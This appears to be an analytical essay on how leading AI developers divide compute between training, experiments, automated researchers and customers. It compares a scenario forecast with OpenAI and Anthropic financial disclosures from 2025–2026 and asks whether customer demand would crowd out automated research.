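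Dean's summary uses rounder numbers and gives customers 20 percent of computing power in late 2027. The table's 13 percent fits the rest of the document better, because Dean expects customers to use about 2 million of the total 15 million H100-equivalents.

The fleet grows 60-fold, so every use gets more compute even where its share falls. Customers get about 24 times as much in late 2027 as in 2024, and training runs get 30 times as much. Compute for experiments grows from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million.

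Dean describes these shares as a best guess, less well informed than the forecasts of how many chips the world will produce. The shares also depend on the scenario's very fast progress, from AI systems that surpass human programmers in early 2027 to superintelligence by the end of that year.

### Dean's reasons for each share

Dean's estimate that training used 40 percent of compute in 2024 is based on two jobs: a four-month pretraining run on 100,000 H100s and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on the same number. Together they would use only about 22 percent of 250,000 H100s over a year, so the estimate must include other training or be too high. In Dean's forecast, the company stops large pretraining runs in 2027 and keeps improving the model it trained in 2026. Training then needs only slightly more compute each quarter, so its share shrinks as the company adds chips.

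The 20 percent for synthetic data is based on a guess about how OpenAI prepared its first reasoning models. Dean imagines GPT-4o generating 500 trillion tokens, of which the company keeps the best 30 trillion, and a larger model generating another 5 trillion that need no filtering. Demand for such data grows along with post-training.

The experiments' share rises because automation makes research labor plentiful, which leaves experiment compute as the bottleneck. Dean holds the automated researchers at 6 percent of the fleet because a larger share would add labor the company did not need and take chips from experiments. This amounts to assuming that σ is below 1. In late 2027, 6 percent is still enough to run 600,000 copies at once, each producing 430 tokens a second.

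Dean based the estimate for customer service on Altman's statement in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. After allowing for growth during the year and for the text that models read as well as write, Dean estimated an average of 2 trillion tokens a day, which would require about 75,000 H100s. In the forecast, customer service's share of computing power falls in 2027 because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research first.

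Monitoring means having one model check the output of the others. Dean assumed that the checker takes a tenth as much compute to run and reads half of all the text, so monitoring needs a twentieth of the compute used for customers and automated researchers. That rule gives about 2 percent for 2024, which matches the table, but only 1 percent for late 2027, when the table shows 4 percent.

### The forecast compared with 2024 to 2026

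Dean's forecast of 1 million H100-equivalents for the leading company's fleet was close to OpenAI's average for 2025, which was about 900,000 if its fleet grew at a steady percentage rate from 384,000 to 1.74 million during the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Dean had expected the leading company to have about 9 percent around then, so compute was concentrating slightly faster than in the scenario.

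The forecast was less accurate about the division between research and customers. Customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, compared with 30 percent in the forecast. Anthropic's customers used about 27 percent of its compute in the first half of 2026, close to Dean's 28 percent, but Dean had modeled the company in the forecast on OpenAI.

The size of training runs differs most from the forecast. In the scenario, the leading company finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 operations in February 2026. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, at least 40 times fewer. Even the 3 × 10^26 that Nesov considered possible for Fable 5 would be about 13 times smaller. Dean expected developers to keep making their training runs much larger until 2027, but so far they have improved their models largely by other means.

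Dean's starting point for experiments also looks too low. According to leaked figures reported by Epoch AI, inference made up 31 percent of OpenAI's compute costs in 2024, close to Dean's figure for customers. But the final training runs of released models cost only about $0.5 billion, or 7 percent of OpenAI's compute, so most of what Dean counted as training must have been unreleased models, scaling tests and other work that Epoch AI groups with experiments.

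If experiment compute includes synthetic data and the training of models that are never released, the company in Dean's late-2027 forecast devotes at least 57 percent of its compute to experiments. By the same definition, OpenAI already devoted about 64 percent in 2024. The jump from 4 to 35 percent is therefore mostly a shift within research from large training runs to smaller tests, and it depends on how Dean separated the two.

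### Five times as much for experiments as for researchers

An informal argument from an online forum, made when OpenAI's o1 was new, holds that a developer would spend at least five times as much on experiments as on running the AI systems that design them. It begins with one person managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Each copy produces 70 tokens a second but works only a quarter of the time, because it spends the rest waiting for experiments to finish. At the public price of $15 per million tokens:

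50 × 70 tokens × ¼ × 31.5 million seconds = 27.6 billion tokens a year

27.6 billion tokens × $15 per million = about $414,000 a year

The price includes Anthropic's profit, so the compute itself costs less, but the calculation leaves out the cost of the text that the copies read. If the developer spent an equal amount on experiments, each copy would have about $8,300 a year, enough to rent roughly one H100 while it waited. A developer would probably prefer larger experiments. Giving the whole team 2,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour would cost $35 million, or 85 times as much as the copies.

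The number five is a judgment about what a developer would choose and does not follow from this arithmetic. The ratio depends on how many chips each team gets, as the following table shows.

| H100s for the team's experiments | Cost per year | Ratio of experiments to inference | Ratio if the copies use 10 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.9 million | 2 | 0.2 |
| 118 | $2.1 million | 5 | 0.5 |
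| 280 | $4.9 million | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | $35 million | 85 | 8.5 |

The third row is close to OpenAI's position at the end of 2025 if about 3,000 researchers shared its research compute. A ratio of at least five is therefore plausible for a developer that gives each current researcher 50 copies. It becomes less plausible with thousands of copies per person, unless the fleet also grows.

Heavy use of long reasoning could also overturn the argument, as the last column shows. The original suggestion that the ratio would be far above five depended on long reasoning not mattering much. The compute that models use per task has risen greatly since the first reasoning models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two causes of the increase. Models now take on larger tasks, and they may also use more compute on a task of a given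 size.

Only the second cause clearly lowers the ratio. A model that uses ten times as many tokens on a job ten times as large still uses the same number per unit of research. The researchers take a larger share of the budget only if the model needs more tokens for the same job. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often inherently require more steps, which suggests that at least some of the rise comes from the first cause.

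Dean's forecast reaches the five-to-one ratio only at the end. Experiments get 1.5 times as much compute as automated researchers in 2026, 2.3 times as much in early 2027 and 5.8 times as much in late 2027. If synthetic data counts as experiment compute, the ratio is already above five in 2026. The two forecasts end at similar ratios, but neither includes a measurement of how much experiment compute an automated researcher can use productively.

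### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

Companies also forecast their own spending, and they order chips and raise money based on those forecasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* relays The Information's account of OpenAI's internal projections from early 2026. The company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. Because the total is split only between training and running models, the training figure presumably includes experiments, which would put research at about 66 percent of the total.

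The projections also give training costs for 2026 and 2027 and expected revenue of $30 billion and $62 billion for those years. OpenAI expected gross margins of 52 to 67 percent in the coming years, so the cost of inference can be estimated from revenue. The table assumes that compute is the only direct cost of serving customers and that the $665 billion begins in 2026.

| Period | Training | Inference | Research's share |
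|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $32 billion | $10 billion to $14 billion | 69% to 76% |
| 2027 | $65 billion | $20 billion to $30 billion | 69% to 76% |
| 2028 to 2030 | $343 billion | $181 billion to $195 billion | 64% to 65% |

Research's share in 2026 would be 64 percent if OpenAI spent $32 billion of its $50 billion compute budget on training. Either way, OpenAI was planning to reverse the decline of 2025, when the share fell to about half. It expected the share to slip again later in the decade, but spending on research compute would still average about $114 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, roughly 14 times the 2025 amount.

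OpenAI's 2025 results are a reason for caution about forecasts, because research received a smaller share of compute spending than the company had planned. OpenAI had forecast revenue of about $13 billion and aimed for a gross margin of 46 percent, so it was planning to spend about $7 billion on serving customers. It had also projected $9 billion for research compute, which would have been 56 percent of the combined spending. But demand exceeded its expectations and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice, which reduced the margin to 33 percent. Inference spending was $8.4 billion, about a fifth higher than planned, and research spending was about a tenth lower, so research's share was about 49 percent.

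The longer-term projections have changed even more. In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $11 billion of cash in 2028. It raised that forecast to $47 billion by the third quarter and to $85 billion in early 2026. *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) reported the middle forecast, and the next forecast added $111 billion to it. Cash burn is the amount by which spending exceeds income, so these figures are much smaller than the compute bill. The Decoder's summary at one point mistakenly describes the whole $665 billion compute bill as cash burn.

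Reports of the total compute bill also differ. A Reuters story in The Manila Times, *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), gave a lower figure than The Information had. In July, OpenAI raised its projection to about $750 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). OODAloop (2026) attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. Neither account breaks down the new total. If OpenAI still planned to spend $440 billion on training, research's share would fall to 59 percent. If it added the entire increase over the earlier $665 billion to training, the share would rise to 70 percent.

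Anthropic's known projections are also totals. The Information reported that OpenAI had projected spending about $235 billion on training and running models through 2028, while Anthropic planned to spend less than a third of that even in its optimistic forecast. That would be less than $78 billion.

Forlini reports that by October 2026, Anthropic's prospectus showed plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. Part of the increase is due to a longer period, since some of the contracts last up to 20 years. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is about the sum of the $567 billion and a further $213.8 billion of conditional capacity.

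These totals don't show how much computing power will go to research or to customers. Anthropic can decide how to use most of this capacity after it arrives. If research kept the 73 percent share it had in the first half of 2026, it would receive about $414 billion of Anthropic's $567 billion.

### Compute that developers already spend on research agents

Developers are already running AI systems for their own research on a growing scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company delegating an increasing share of AI development to AI. OpenAI reported that internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months as a share of its research compute. This roughly matches Epoch AI's finding of monthly doubling, which would produce a 64-fold increase over six months.

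These figures show the rate of growth but not the level. Dean forecasts that automated research will use 4 percent of all compute in 2026, which is nearly 6 percent of research compute. OpenAI would have matched that in July if the share had been about 0.06 percent in January. The growth cannot continue for long, because a share of 2 percent that doubled every month would pass 50 percent within five months.

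Anthropic is reportedly willing to give up billions of dollars of inference revenue so that its own employees can use its models, which allows a rough estimate of internal use as a share of its compute spending. If "billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion a year and the gross margin is 85 percent, the compute that would have earned this revenue costs $300 million to $750 million a year. Anthropic's compute bill was running at about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so internal use would be about 2 to 4 percent of the total. That is near Dean's figure, but the revenue range is a guess, and some of the employees who use the models work in sales or law.

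Company accounts are unlikely to reveal the amount. When an agent writes code for an experiment, one supplier may charge for the chips that run the agent and the chips that run the experiment on the same bill. Accountants would record both as research and development. Anthropic's prospectus uses an even broader category, a single line for all compute and infrastructure.

A developer that measured inference separately from training would still have to distinguish the inference used by research agents from the inference used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. It would also have to decide whether to value internal use at the price customers pay or at the cost of the chips. At an 85 percent margin, the first figure would be nearly seven times the second.

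Measurements made inside the companies could avoid these problems. Anthropic has begun to publish some and plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who would have access to its internal systems and data to monitor the measurements. For a forecast like Dean's, the most useful figures would be the chip-hours used by research agents and those used by the experiments the agents start.

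## Whether customer demand would crowd out research

Automated researchers would need chips at the same time as paying customers. One argument holds that the customers would get them, leaving a developer with AI systems that can do research but too little compute for them to do it with. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer cannot add compute quickly.
2. Customer demand grows faster than the developer's compute.
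3. One more chip is worth more to the developer if it serves customers than if it does research.
4. Automated researchers cannot make much progress without more experiments.

Customer demand can displace research for a time, as it did in March 2025 when OpenAI borrowed research chips for its image generator. It would have to displace research for years to hold back automated research.

### Renting chips at short notice

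New chips take 18 to 24 months to arrive, and Anthropic's cautious planning makes a shortage likely in the meantime. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, to be sure it can pay its bills. If those forecasts are accurate, demand will exceed the plan about nine times in ten.

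A developer that runs short of computing power can rent more, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, when it rented $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic named the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the main causes.

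The company could afford the extra cost. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more than usual, the premium came to about $1.7 billion, or a tenth of the quarter's revenue.

Renting more computing power becomes harder when several developers run short at once. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. One developer can escape a shortage by outbidding the others, but they cannot all do so at once. Supply is therefore much closer to fixed for the industry than for any one company.

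### Whether demand outgrows compute

In the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, the cost of serving customers rose by only 135 percent, to $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is the same amount that the reported 85 percent margin implies. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but this exceeds the company's entire compute bill of $8.9 billion for the period, so it probably includes pay and other research costs.)

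Anthropic spent about 88 cents serving each dollar's worth of customer requests in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. The company can't count on another such drop, and if this cost stops falling, inference spending will have to grow as fast as revenue. Competition could make it grow faster by pushing prices down. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. After a price cut, the company has to process more text to earn the same amount, which takes more chips unless efficiency improves as fast as prices fall.

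The third quarter may be a better guide to the future than the first half. Revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter, and compute expense grew about 78 percent. If Anthropic paid 50 percent more than usual for the short-term compute and had used none in the second quarter, the third quarter's capacity would have cost about 48 percent more than the second quarter's at normal prices. On those assumptions, capacity grew about as fast as revenue. Kahn notes that Anthropic also expects its revenue growth to slow over time.

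Demand also depends on price. A developer with more requests than it can handle can raise its prices until demand matches its capacity, so whether demand exceeds compute depends as much on the developer's pricing as on its customers.

### What one more chip is worth

Anthropic earns $6.67 for every dollar it spends on customer inference, but because that figure is an average, the company's chip purchases are better evidence of what one more chip is worth to it.

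In the third quarter, roughly 75% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research. The company could have met extra demand by taking chips from research, but it rented expensive capacity instead. This suggests that it valued the chips it would have taken from research at no less than the short-term rental price. The evidence is imperfect because Anthropic signed some of the rental contracts months earlier, before it knew what demand would be. OpenAI made the opposite choice in 2025, so a developer's preference can change with circumstances.

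A developer that turns customers away could lose more than the immediate sale. Amodei said a capacity shortage could send customers to competitors, and many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. But a developer that neglected research would lose customers too. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change whose models perform best.

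The argument has a deeper problem, because its claim about experiments weakens its claim about what chips are worth. If automated researchers need experiments and cannot easily replace them with more thought, each extra unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable once such researchers are plentiful, since more good ideas are waiting to be tested. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, making researchers 100 times as productive, with the division of compute unchanged, makes one more unit of experiment compute almost four times as valuable for research. If customer demand had not changed, the developer would move chips to research.

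If automated researchers can easily replace experiments with thought, a shortage of compute for experiments matters less. But the developer will then want to run many more researchers, which also takes chips. Customers would still compete with research, but for the chips that run researchers instead of those that run experiments. The evidence on σ cannot settle whether experiments are easy or hard to replace, but neither case supports the whole argument.

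The value of serving customers would have to rise as fast as the value of research for customer demand to crowd out research. This could happen, because an AI system that can do a researcher's job can probably do many other highly paid jobs, and companies would pay a lot for it.

### A smaller share of a larger fleet

Even if customers did win a larger share, research would not necessarily have less compute than before. If a developer's fleet grows by a factor g while customer inference's share rises from s₀ to s₁, research compute changes by a factor of:

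g × (1 − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₀)

Suppose customers' share rises from 50 to 75 percent. Research's share halves, from 50 to 25 percent. If the fleet doubles in the meantime, research has as much compute as before:

2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 1

If the fleet quadruples, research has twice as much:

4 × 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 2

Research compute shrinks only if customers' share of total compute rises above 1 − (1 − s₀) ÷ g, where s₀ is their starting share and g is the factor by which total compute grows. Serving customers accounted for about 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 and about 51 percent of OpenAI's in 2025. The table below applies the formula to both companies, treating these shares of spending as shares of capacity. The figures in brackets show how much customer inference would have to grow to reach the threshold.

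| Growth of the fleet | Anthropic, starting from 27% | OpenAI, starting from 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 82% (12-fold) | 88% (7-fold) |
| 3-fold | 76% (8-fold) | 84% (5-fold) |
| 1.9-fold | 62% (4.3-fold) | 74% (2.8-fold) |
| 1.5-fold | 51% (2.9-fold) | 67% (2.0-fold) |

Anthropic's fleet is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its customers' use of compute would have to grow 12-fold in a year to leave research with less than it started with. Anthropic's spending on customer inference grew 2.4-fold in the year to mid-2026. Its research compute will therefore not shrink as long as the fleet keeps growing at roughly its recent rate. OpenAI's research is more exposed because customers already use a larger share of its compute.

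Crowding out can be serious even if the amount of research compute doesn't fall. In the example with the quadrupled fleet, research would have had four times its original compute if its share had stayed at 50 percent, but it has only half that amount. At that growth rate the fleet doubles every six months, so the developer reaches any given amount of research compute six months later than it would have otherwise.

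Six months could matter a great deal if a competitor were automating its research at the same time. If every developer lost the same proportion of its research compute to customers, their relative positions would stay the same, but research across the industry would slow.

### How customers pay for research

The calculation so far takes the fleet's growth as given, but the fleet grows partly because revenue from customers pays for more chips, both for research and for serving their requests.

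Until recently, investors provided most of this money. Anthropic's compute expense was more than 10 times its revenue in 2023 and 1.6 times in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was $33.2 billion and compute expense was $18.8 billion. At an 85 percent margin, serving customers cost about $5 billion and left $28 billion, twice the roughly $14 billion spent on research compute. Pay and other costs exceeded the remainder, so the company made an operating loss of $1.3 billion. But Sacra reports that operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, partly because some expenses, such as stock given to employees, do not require cash.

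At these margins, moving a chip from research to serving customers can leave research with more compute. If short-term capacity costs 50 percent more than usual, the revenue from the chip could rent 4.4 times as much capacity as research lost. This is an upper limit, since some of the revenue has to pay staff. It also assumes that customers are waiting to buy at current prices and that chips are available to rent. Even if only a quarter of the revenue went to compute for research, research would gain slightly more compute than it lost.

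Revenue also helps a developer make much larger commitments. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026, showed planned spending of $542 billion to $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. A week later, the company put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, and on November 10 it raised this to $900.9 billion. The later totals are not directly comparable with the first because they include leases and short-term commitments. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

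The $895.4 billion includes the $213.8 billion of conditional or cancellable capacity, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The payments are spread over almost two decades.

| Period | Commitments, November 10 total |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| Mostly 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion |

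Anthropic's compute expense in the 12 months to September 2026 was about $21.8 billion, so the payments due in the next 12 months are 3.2 times as large. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If that continues and the payments match the capacity delivered, Anthropic's compute will grow about fourfold over the year. The payments will not match capacity exactly, because a company may pay for some capacity before it can use it.

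At that rate, customers' share of compute would have to rise from 27 to 82 percent before research lost any. However, the existing contracts do not support that growth for long. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, only 66 percent more than in the first year.

### When the bills favor customers

Large commitments also create pressure to serve customers, because the developer has to pay for the chips even if they bring in no revenue. EconoTimes notes that some of Anthropic's agreements may require payment for capacity it does not use. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Signed customer contracts guarantee only $13.8 billion.

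Borrowing and supplier financing can cover some of the gap. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Lenders expect repayment from future revenue, so this money only postpones the pressure.

The pressure on research depends on the gross margin, because revenue covers the compute bill only if research's share of computing power is no larger than that margin. If competition halved Anthropic's prices while its costs stayed the same, the margin would fall from 85 to 70 percent, and the minimum share of computing power that would have to go to customers for revenue to cover the bill would rise from 15 to 30 percent.

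OpenAI had a margin of 33 percent in 2025, so its revenue would have covered its whole compute bill only if serving customers had made up about 67 percent of its compute spending. Serving customers made up about half, and investors paid the rest of the bill. A developer in that position can keep devoting a large share of its compute to research only as long as investors are willing to fund it.

Low prices could crowd out research more than high demand does. When customers pay well, a developer can cover the cost of all its chips by using a small share of them to serve customers, but if a price war cuts its margin, it has to use a larger share.

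### The limit on outgrowing the world's supply

A developer can use revenue to get more chips, but two or three developers cannot indefinitely increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

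In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of total supply and grow at those rates. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as total supply. If the five best-supplied developers started with 40 percent and all grew this fast, they would reach 80 percent in about two and a half years.

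OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth. It expects its data centers' power capacity to reach the "low double digits" in gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, after growing threefold a year until then. Better chips will make computing capacity grow faster than power capacity.

Total supply could grow faster, but this would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers is nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, spending would have to more than double every year for their fleets to keep quadrupling. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

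If spending stopped growing instead, the stock of chips would still grow for years. Suppose the stock has tripled in the past year, so two thirds of it is new. Suppose also that developers spend the same amount on chips each year, and that chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If companies retired no chips, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

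Growth at these rates would make research much more vulnerable. In the table above, a doubling of customer inference reduces OpenAI's research compute when the fleet grows only 1.5-fold. Revenue from customers would also help less, because the developer could get more chips mainly by outbidding other companies. The argument that revenue finances research is strongest now, while the leaders hold a small share of world supply, and will weaken as their share grows.

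Slower growth in computing power would affect more than automated research. Competitors would face the same limit, and better algorithms would still let developers do more with the chips they had. But customers would be more likely to take compute from research year after year once growth slowed than during the present boom.

### If research crowded out customers

Automated research could also become so valuable that a developer shifts compute from customers to research. Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for the point when AI agents can build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the company's core business plan.

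In its November amendment, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic told investors that future models "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic says that no current model meets this definition, but that it has been slow to notice large accelerations before and could be again. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so the company had a reason to present the acceleration as near.

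A developer in this position could raise prices, limit how much customers use or keep its best models to itself. At the extreme, it could give every chip to research. Anthropic already uses 73 percent of its compute for research, so this would increase its research compute by only 37 percent. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it would get the same increase in less than three months by waiting. In Tadepalli's model, in which progress depends on research compute to the power of 0.45, the extra compute would speed up research by about 15 percent. But Anthropic would give up about $17 billion of revenue a quarter and much of its ability to buy more chips.

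OpenAI would gain more, because research had only about half of its compute in 2025. It could double its research compute, which would speed up research by 38 percent in the same model and save six months of waiting. For either company, the choice would make more sense if a few months' lead over competitors were decisive, or if customers' money could not buy more chips.

Raising prices is a cheaper way to free chips for research. If Anthropic raised its prices by 50 percent and customers cut their usage by a quarter, its revenue would rise by about 13 percent and its research compute by 9 percent. But if customers could easily switch to a competitor and cut their usage by half, research compute would rise by 18 percent and revenue would fall by a quarter.

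### Keeping the best models for internal use

A developer can also let customers keep using older models while its own researchers use the best one. This frees few chips if customers send the older models as many requests as before. It could still save a lot of compute if customers would otherwise have switched to the best model and that model needs many more chips to run.

The other advantage is secrecy. Competitors can train their models on a released model's output, as Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing with Claude. A developer that used its best model only internally would speed up its research without giving competitors any output to train on.

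R&D World reported that Anthropic at first made its Claude Mythos model available only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium working on software security. This is only a partial precedent for withholding a model to save compute, because the company's concern was misuse. Anthropic has since sold the public Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but different safeguards. Sacra lists Fable 5.1's price as 2.5 times that of the company's Opus 5.5, and that higher price also limits how much customers use it.

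Competition makes withholding a model costly unless the developer is well ahead. If OpenAI offered a better model than the one Anthropic was willing to sell, Anthropic's customers could move within weeks. Anthropic was cutting its prices in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that its customers had alternatives. A developer whose automated researchers gave it a long lead would be freer to withhold its best model, since its second-best could still be the best on the market.

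Contracts with customers are a weaker obstacle to shifting computing power to research. Anthropic has been encouraging businesses to sign multi-year agreements with minimum spending in return for lower prices. But the $13.8 billion that customers had committed by the end of September was less than one quarter's revenue. Most of Anthropic's sales come from customers who can leave and presumably have little claim on future capacity either. Its contracts with suppliers restrict it far more, because it needs revenue to pay the suppliers.

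Shareholders may want Anthropic to favor customers, or at least profits. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester expects investors to demand predictable growth and profitability, and to put pressure on the company's pricing. But ordinary shareholders have little power to enforce such demands. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot use their votes to shift computing power to customers, though they can make new capital more expensive for Anthropic by selling their shares.

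凤凰网 reports that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design new frontier models entirely on its own, without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. The company is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in charge of frontier development. If people have to review the important steps, their review may limit how many extra chips research can use productively, and so how much Anthropic would gain by moving chips from customer service to research.

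Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If it stopped selling its models, those funds would cover its existing compute commitments for less than two years, even if it spent nothing on staff.
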